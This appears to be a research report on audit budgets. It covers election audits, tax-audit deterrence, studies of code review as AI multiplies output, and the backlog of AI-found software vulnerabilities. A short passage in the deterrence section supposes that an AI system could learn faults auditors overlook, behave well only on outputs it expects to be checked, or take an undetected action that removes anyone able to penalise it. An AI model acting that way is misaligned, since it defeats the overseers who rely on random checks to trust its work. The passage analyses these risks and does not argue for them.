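The officials are making a claim about a total, so they can tolerate individual errors. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) describes a different type of audit, a statewide review of ballot images, that found discrepancies on 204 of 4.2 million ballots. None would have changed the outcome of any of the 1,155 contests. A reader who needs every claim in a document to be true can't tolerate any errors.

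They also have a trustworthy record in the paper ballots, which an error in the counting software can't alter. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots, the audit "might be mere theater." Human counters make mistakes too. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that Campbell County's audit produced ten discrepancies, all caused by the people counting. Officials could settle each one by looking at the paper again.

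Keeping such a record can take far longer than checking the sample. Before drawing ballots at random, officials need an accurate list of how many ballots are in each box, which they usually get by counting them all by hand. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) estimate in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that this preparation takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks and testing the machine's own counts against hand counts of a few boxes. In their model of California with a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster. Until officials adopt such a method, preparation will still take longer the more ballots there are, even when the sample is tiny.

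Finally, the officials can fall back on a full hand count. They can stop early when the evidence is good because bad evidence leads to more checking. Lindeman and Stark's guarantee holds only if the audit continues until the stopping rule is satisfied or the hand count is complete. An organisation that checks 61 AI outputs, finds several faults and has nobody available to check more would not have that guarantee, even though it used the same sample size.

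Some uses of AI fit these conditions well. Suppose an AI system sorts a million customer complaints into two categories, delivery and price, and reports that delivery leads by ten percentage points. If the company keeps the original complaints, checks 61 random ones and finds that the system sorted each correctly, it has as much evidence that delivery leads as the election officials have for their result. But it still wouldn't know whether the system sorted any particular customer's complaint correctly, so it would need to check far more of them if it used the labels to decide who gets a refund.

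### Deterrence by random audit

Tax authorities examine a small share of returns but still influence people whose returns they never open. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses how often to check. Random audits can improve behaviour as well as catch offenders. The formulas given so far leave out this effect on behaviour.

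A simple version shows how low the audit rate can go. Suppose a taxpayer gains g by hiding income if nobody notices, and pays the tax plus a penalty P if an audit uncovers it. If r is the chance of getting caught, hiding income has a negative expected return when

r > g ÷ (g + P)

At 5% coverage and 80% detection, r is 4%, so the penalty has to be more than 24 times the gain. If an audit would catch 20% of offenders, a penalty of just over four times the gain is enough. The threat of an audit must also remain credible. Once nearly everyone complies, audits find little and look like a waste of money, but stopping them gives people a reason to cheat again. An authority can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance.

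Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues analysed a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income they declare themselves. Neither had an effect on income that employers, banks and other third parties report to the authority, where there was almost no evasion to begin with.

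The Danish result supports deterrence only for people who can choose whether to hide income. When the tax authority already has an independent figure for someone's wages, hiding them is pointless, whether or not the person gets a letter threatening an audit. For AI output, the nearest equivalent to that figure is a mechanical check that covers every item, and an organisation that can build one has less need to threaten audits.

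Deterrence applies most directly to the people and companies behind AI systems. A contractor who submits unchecked AI text, or a developer who skips a required test, can understand a penalty and act to avoid it. Random audits with serious consequences could make them check more of their own work, which would add hours to the audit budget that the auditor doesn't have to supply.

Deterrence carries over less well to the AI system itself. Many false claims in AI-written documents are ordinary mistakes, and the chance of an audit can't lead a system to leave out a claim it hasn't identified as false. During training, developers can penalise the faults that a random audit finds, which makes similar behaviour less likely afterwards. If the audit catches 4% of faults, making each penalty 25 times as large gives the same average penalty as catching them all, but the system gets far fewer examples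 to learn from. It may also learn to produce the kinds of faults that auditors overlook.

Once the system is in use, a penalty can deter it only if it anticipates the penalty and acts to avoid it. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether a model does this. Even a system that does might take a risk if one undetected action gained it enough, or if the action left nobody able to impose the penalty. Deterrence also requires that the system can't tell which outputs people will check, since otherwise it could behave well only on those. Election officials guard against the same problem by choosing ballots in public after the votes are in. For Pennsylvania's audit in November 2026, ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce the 20-digit number that determined which batches counties would count, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department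 of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

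## A software company that doubled its output

Software companies record every change to their programs and who checked it, so they are a good place to measure how fast-growing output affects coverage. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines it would add or remove. In code review, one or more colleagues read the change, comment on it, request any revisions and approve it. Somebody then merges it into the program.

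In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions favoured the plan, since the company did not cap spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

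### How much of the increase came from AI

The order reached everyone at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of management pressure. But developers began using the AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code, in different months, so He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. If the order led everybody to open 10% more pull requests in August, the 10% appears in both changes and cancels out.

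The method assumes that without AI, the output of the developers who adopted it would have changed in the same way as the others'. Their output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But the assumption would be wrong if developers tended to adopt AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use had raised a developer's output by 46% by April 2026. About 12% came at the start and the rest as use accumulated. But productive developers also use the tools more, so cause and effect may partly run the other way. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, found average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but how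 much is uncertain.

The cause made little difference to the reviewers, because they had the same pull requests to read either way. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Because of this growth, a count of pull requests understates the increase in reading. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026.

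### More reviews and lower coverage

Over the same period, the number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. These are company-wide trends, not difference-in-differences estimates, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

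The table converts the shares into quantities, starting from 1,000 pull requests and assuming that the earlier shares applied in early 2025. The numbers and growth rates are calculated from He and colleagues' figures, and the shares approved without comment are found by subtraction.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
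| Approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 890 | 2,110 | 2.4 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |

People at this company reviewed 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but coverage fell because 3.1 times as many arrived. Each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before, and would have had to handle about twice as many to keep coverage at 89%. The number of unreviewed pull requests grew ninefold, because the total roughly tripled and so did the unreviewed share.

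Pull requests also took longer for a time. In 2025, the slowest tenth of those merged came to take 66 hours or more from start to finish, and that figure then fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer pull requests were receiving written human comments, not because reviewers had caught up. Among those that did receive one, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

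### Coverage and depth

Coverage counts a pull request as checked whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds. Depth, meaning how closely the reviewer examines the change, affects the detection rate and needs its own measure. As a rough sign of depth, He and colleagues used written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, so most of the added load was approved without comment. Coverage and the share of reviews with comments both fell at this company, whereas in the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues examined, coverage of changes without AI held steady and only the comments thinned out.

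A hypothetical calculation shows how the two declines combine. Suppose 2% of pull requests are faulty, and human reviewers catch 60% of faults when they leave comments and 10% when they approve silently. Of the first 1,000 pull requests, 20 are faulty, and the reviewers catch about six and miss 14. Of the later 3,100, 62 are faulty, and the reviewers catch about 11 and miss 51. They catch almost twice as many faults as before but miss more than three times as many. Automated reviewers would catch some of the 51, but the company's data don't show how many.

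An approval without comments can still be careful, since an AI reviewer may already have raised the points a person would once have made. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now dealt with the small problems.

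Other answers suggest that reviewers were looking less closely. 47% said that since AI-assisted coding began, they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Similarly, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% said less often. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who found reviewing hardest may have been the most willing to answer. Still, the answers fit the pattern of silent approvals at the other company.

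Newman and colleagues also found a reason why each check may now need more time. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly and a beginner's closely. The author's reputation no longer helps when reviewers can't tell how much attention the author paid to what the AI wrote. One interviewee said every pull request now needed the scrutiny once reserved for an intern's. Asking the author is also less useful, because 49% of developers reported that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% reported that this happened less often.

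### Signs of harm

If weaker review had let many more faults through, the company's later records should contain some trace of them, but He and colleagues found little. The share of pull requests merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and AI-labelled changes merged about as often as the same author's other changes. These merge rates are weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code.

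Reverts are better evidence, because a revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change after somebody found a problem with it. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labelled changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The two increases did not differ significantly after seven days or after 14.

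These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They are much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. People revert a change only when they know it is faulty, and a fault in code that runs only at the end of the financial year does not show up within two weeks. Neither does a security hole that no attacker has found. The test for follow-up fixes also misses any repair that a colleague makes, and its baseline is noisy, because authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of merged pull requests anyway.

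The researchers also had no records of bugs reported or features released. Reverts don't measure the damage from an outage, and one bad outage can do more harm than hundreds of minor mistakes. They also miss code that works but is hard to maintain. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 39% of developers said they now more often saw code that duplicated something the program could already do, and 26% said they saw it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the problem it was written for but would have broken the way nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

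The company's least reassuring figure is the number of bug fixes per developer, which grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or they may have been fixing new ones. He and colleagues can't tell which without the company's bug records. Part of the increase may also come from labelling, because the researchers sorted pull requests by title and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

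The company's records may also show little trouble because human reviewers rarely caught serious bugs in the first place. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that AI agents make human inspection unnecessary, draws on earlier studies in which reviewers mostly corrected style, suggested small improvements and asked about intent. One of these studies, at Microsoft, concluded that code review does not find bugs, meaning deep errors of logic. If that is right, a company could cut human review by a quarter without seeing many more reverts. It would lose readable code and people who understand it, but those losses take longer to appear. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people stopped catching. The company's data are compatible with both explanations, and also with a growing number of faults that nobody has found yet.

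One immediate drawback was that AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments from people but did not go through more rounds of revision.

Longer reviews are not necessarily better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, and different participants saw the same passage with and without the label. Participants looked longer at labelled code, by as much as 60% for one complex passage. However, their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length, which suggests they did not read it in finer detail. Many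 said afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one company with generous budgets and a strong push towards AI, so they suggest reading the gain in output as an upper bound, not an industry average. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The company's AI labels weren't random either, and if developers gave AI the safer jobs, AI-labelled changes would look better than AI code in general. The records of who used AI were also incomplete, since 36 of the 113 developers the researchers counted as non-users had opened at least one AI-labelled pull request.

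### How fast people can read code

The company could try to restore coverage by having reviewers read faster. Most measurements of how reading speed affects defect detection are decades old and come from formal inspections, in which team members prepared separately and then met to review the code. Michael Fagan published the first evaluation of the method in 1976. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), inspectors of an IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines, while tests of the individual parts found eight.

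Later researchers compared inspections at different speeds, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several of their results. In one, inspectors who sped up from 50 to 200 lines an hour found 62% fewer errors in the same amount of code. The table shows measurements that Russell published in 1991, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
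|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

People who read code five times as fast found 78% fewer errors per thousand lines, but almost the same number per hour. A team with a fixed audit budget would therefore cover more code by reading faster, but catch almost no additional errors. If the code was similar at every speed, the fastest readers missed at least 29 errors per thousand lines that the slowest would have found. But the code may have differed, since people tend to read simple code quickly and it has fewer errors to find. This could explain part of the apparent effect of speed.

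Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, dealt with part of the problem by adjusting for each developer's ability. Their data came from the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own work and record the results. Review speed still mattered after the adjustment. At the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in the code. At an organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), peer reviewers found 68% of defects at slightly over 200 lines an hour. Even at a careful pace, reviewers could miss a third to a half of the defects.

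The size of each review also matters. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, and recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied is 61 lines, well under that limit. But in April 2026, an average of 14% of each developer's pull requests had 500 lines or more, up from 10% in early 2025.

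Newer studies mostly measure how reviewers spread their attention, and they have similar findings. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. They also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a study of security flaws in Google's Chromium OS project, which compared 516 reviews that caught a flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviews were more likely to catch the flaw if they were longer, and less likely if the change was spread over more directories.

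The link between attention and later bugs is weaker than these results might suggest. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The smallest pull requests did worse than those with about ten files, perhaps because they gave reviewers too little context. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a fix later. This doesn't prove that comments are useless, since reviewers may comment most on the most troublesome code, but it is a reason not to use the number of comments to measure safety.

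The value of an hour of review also depends on the reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers with more experience with a part of a program miss significantly fewer defects in it. When the number of reviewers grows by half in little more than a year, many of the new ones may lack that experience. The audit budget would then grow by less than the headcount.

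At the old limit of 200 lines an hour, carefully reviewing everything that one developer at the company changed in a month would have taken about 26 hours in early 2025 and about 63 in April 2026. That is an increase from roughly six hours a week to more than 14. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among research software engineers, 84% spent five hours or less, according to *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025). The review-time estimates are crude, because the line counts include deleted lines and machine-generated files that nobody needs to study. But if there is about one reviewer for each author, the early 2025 output just about fits into a normal reviewing week, while the April 2026 output is too much.

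## Code review across hundreds of firms: does checking hold back output?

Two large studies from 2026, one of about 700 firms and the other of more than 100,000 developers, address whether code reviewers are falling behind and whether firms finish less software as a result. One company's records can't answer these questions for other firms. Economic theory gives a reason to expect such problems.

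### The economics of scarce checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model two costs. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result can't fall as fast, because checking takes the time of people with enough experience to judge the work. As the gap between the two costs widens, AI agents can do more work that nobody can afford to check. The verifiable share is the part of the agents' work that people can afford to check. Coverage may be lower, since an organisation can decide against checks it could afford.

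The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm may profit from releasing unchecked work because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose it costs $300 to check a software change that has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. If the firm would pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $100, so it saves money by skipping the check. The total expected loss is $1,000, so the check would be worth its price even if it caught only half of such faults. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause. Competition gives firms, including AI developers, more reason to skip checks.

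They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing its simpler parts for years, and firms are giving those parts to AI. Meanwhile, experts write down what they know, and firms use it to train the systems that replace them.

These conclusions come from a model in which the economists assume how the two costs behave, without estimating either from company data. Their one supporting observation is that the first AI products to become popular were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. The gap would stop growing if tools made checking cheaper as quickly as AI makes production cheaper. The economists doubt that AI checkers can do this safely, because the checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check.

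In a survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that their review discussions now felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed, which gives some support to one part of the theory. But these answers only describe how reviewing feels, and it will take years to find out whether fewer people become good reviewers.

### Longer waits for approval

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms monitor their engineering teams. The records cover work from the first lines of code to the finished task. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, as in the study of the single company, but compared whole firms. They consider early and late adopters comparable because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and small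 trials, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth.

They measured finished software by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. They also counted completed epics, which are whole projects or features.

Two versions of the paper give different results. The August figures below come from the paper and two press reports: UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* for the figures on comments, and Hale (2026), *AI agents are great at writing new code*, for the delay. The November figures come from a software developer's summary of the updated paper, Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

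| After firms adopted AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Delay | +49%, from submission to merging | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

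The 49% increase is from 7.03 days to 10.48. These are calendar days, and a pull request may spend most of them waiting, so they don't show how many hours reviewers worked. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself lasted 58.5% longer.

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but in November they estimated a rise of 13.7%, using data from 720,542 engineers. Press reports that AI agents had no effect on finished software were therefore too strong, and the effect may grow as firms learn to use newer tools. In both versions of the paper, however, finished work grew much less than the amount of code. Firms might have been finishing larger tasks rather than more of them, but in August Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take and found no sign of this.

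These firms mostly responded to the extra code by waiting longer and checking more. According to UA.News, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. This is a safer result than at the single company, where more code was merged without human review.

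Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew the claim after seeing these results, but notes that firms that pay to monitor their engineering may be more disciplined than most. The study also has no data on outages. One engineer among the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code. The engineer's company then required a senior colleague to approve all such code.

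At these firms, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews; the share would have been 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Hiring would therefore be a slow way to enlarge the audit budget, because new reviewers would first have to learn the code.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The figures here come from the version of 27 May 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption may have been using AI privately. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers also ran the same test on coding tools without AI to see whether the method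 produced false effects.

The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds one project's code, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
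| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase shrinks at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. But most of the shrinkage happens before code review. Measured as a multiple, the increase falls by a factor of about seven between lines of code and pull requests, and by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases. Some of the first drop may occur only because AI writes longer code for the same job. Code review can explain at most part of the second drop, because testing, merging and the decision to release also come after a developer opens a pull request.

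In November, Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) gave figures for the same study that seem to come from a later version, with more than 500,000 developers and a 240% rise in weekly code changes. The rise in releases was still 30%.

Demirer and colleagues measured the human limit by estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, or how easily one can replace the other. It ranges from zero, where more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, to very high values, where either can do the other's job. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to zero, so neither can easily replace the other.

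A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of AI input and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. Then

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.

| AI input | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
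| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Increasing AI input tenfold without more human effort raises output by about 26%, nearly all of it from the first doubling. After that, adding any amount of AI increases output very little, but doubling human effort doubles it.

This example assumes equal weights. In the full model, AI's output passes through several stages and is combined with new human effort at each one. The 0.25 covers all of that effort, so it doesn't measure code review alone. Demirer and colleagues also assumed that human effort is the limit when they fitted their model to the pattern in the first table. If something else caused the pattern, such as a lack of users, the estimate would be wrong.

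Overloaded reviewers can also lower a product's quality, even when AI improves every other step. In an example from Infobae, a product is good only if five steps all go right. If each step goes right 90% of the time, the product is good 59% of the time. If AI raises four of the steps to 99% but the extra work overloads the reviewers and the fifth step drops to 60%, the product is good only 57.6% of the time.

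### Is review really the limit?

A longer review doesn't prove that reviewers hold back output. If every change takes three and a half days longer, the firm can still finish as many changes in a year. Output falls short only if the queue keeps growing, reviewers reject or send back more changes, or reviewing takes time that people would have spent coding. Chen and Stratton's evidence of extra revisions and lost coding time supports their explanation better than the delay does.

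Planning could also limit output. If managers create the same number of Jira issues as before, engineers can't resolve many more of them, however fast reviews are. Developers might then fill the time with code that nobody needs, which would also lengthen the review queue. The survey by Newman and colleagues provides weak evidence of this. 38% of developers said they now saw pull requests for something unimportant or unnecessary more often, and 25% said less often, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

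In slides for a Stanford course, computer scientist Andrew Ng calls product management the new bottleneck because engineers using AI can build prototypes faster than teams can get feedback and decide what to build next. He says some teams are moving towards one product manager per engineer. The slides give his view of the industry and include no measurements.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has grown since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown, and a larger share of them find almost no audience. The researchers can't tell whether many of the new apps are poor or users need time to discover them. Faster review would do little for an app that nobody wants. However, these marketplaces leave out the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, which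 is probably much of what the firms in the Jellyfish data produce.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 firms that use its models. According to Inc. Russia, interviewees most often complained about the volume of AI output that people must check, which came up 49 times, compared with 43 for resistance from staff, 42 for the need for expert checks and testing, 13 for customers' scepticism and four for regulation. But checking had cancelled out the time saved in only 5% of the nearly 300 uses of AI in the study, and other stages of the work had limited the benefit in 6%. The sample isn't representative of firms that aren't Anthropic's customers.

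At one of these companies, staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application after automation had supposedly made two minutes enough. If two minutes was enough, the same staff could have made five times as many checks. But they may have been right to take longer, and it isn't clear from the interviews whether they were.

Some delays also have little to do with reviewers' hours. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* describes 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, using data from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Changes made by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. One reason, which hiring reviewers wouldn't fix, is that an agent's change may have no clear owner, so nobody is responsible for getting it reviewed.

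Review therefore limits output at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, but nobody has shown that finished software would grow as fast as code if that limit disappeared. Their projection is the most optimistic case. According to Woodruff, their model projects that output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current speed, and 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Weak demand or slow planning could keep a firm well below the higher figure. Even so, a manager who believes that figure has a strong reason to shorten reviews, and approval times fall both when reviewers have better tools and when they have stopped reading the code.

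### Public projects

Open-source projects show what happens where no employer pays people to review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular public GitHub repositories. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
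| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People were recorded as taking part in reviewing 5,350 of these, or about 16%. The 4,034 mixed reviews made up 31.09% of all reviewed pull requests, as the paper's table shows. The figure of 40.34% in its text is wrong.

The true rate of human checking could be higher or lower than 16%. Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) read and approved it without leaving a comment. But they count a change as having human review if somebody wrote only "thanks" or told an AI agent to fix something. Instructions to agents made up 28% of the human comments. Some of the unreviewed changes may also never have gone into use.

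In repositories that had pull requests from both people and agents, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones, so the low rate doesn't show that people neglect AI's work in particular. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on changes by people. A project that measures human oversight by counting comments would therefore include many that don't evaluate the change.

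### What helped reviewers keep up

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. The researchers asked which measures developers had used or seen in use, and which two had helped most. The last column divides the second figure by the first, because few developers could vote for a measure that few teams had tried.

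| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Approximate share of users who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Authors submit only work that is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
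| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Teams hold training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Teams discuss norms for good reviewing | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Adding people or hours ranked near the bottom, although it is the most direct way to enlarge an audit budget. The popular measures mostly reduce the work each check takes. Reviewers spend less time on a change if its author has already found the mistakes and explained what the change is for. One engineering manager asked his team to run an AI reviewer on every change before submitting it, then ran it again himself to see whether they had. Authors' checks take time too, but most teams have more authors than people who know a given part of the code well.

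These answers record what developers believe helped. The researchers didn't check whether any of the measures shortened queues or caught more faults. Developers who had seen only one or two measures had few to choose from when picking favourites, which may make the rarer ones, such as training, look more helpful than they are.

Many reviewers saved time by checking less. Among the developers who answered a separate question about attention, 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most. Such triage works only as well as the reviewer's guess about where the faults are. Only 34% had set aside more time for review.

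The 82% of developers who had tried using AI to review code were slightly more likely than the rest to report difficulty keeping up. Overloaded reviewers probably turn to AI more often, so this doesn't mean AI made keeping up harder. Most of those asked about its effects said it had made their reviews better and faster. But 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, so a person still had to look for those.

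## Security flaws found by AI and the people who must confirm them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. AI systems now find thousands of vulnerabilities, but users stay exposed until somebody confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a fix and releases it. Anybody can run an AI to look for flaws, but most of the checking falls to the maintainers of the affected software, who are often volunteers. Inside a software company, by contrast, the people who check AI-written code work for the firm that wanted it.

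### From detection to repair

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model not released to the public, to find vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published counts of what became of the results. In the table, the high-severity figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the all-severity counts for the same date come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November counts come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and include findings by other Claude models. The last column is calculated from the two sets of all-severity counts.

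| Stage | High or critical severity, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November | Average added per week, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Assessed | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
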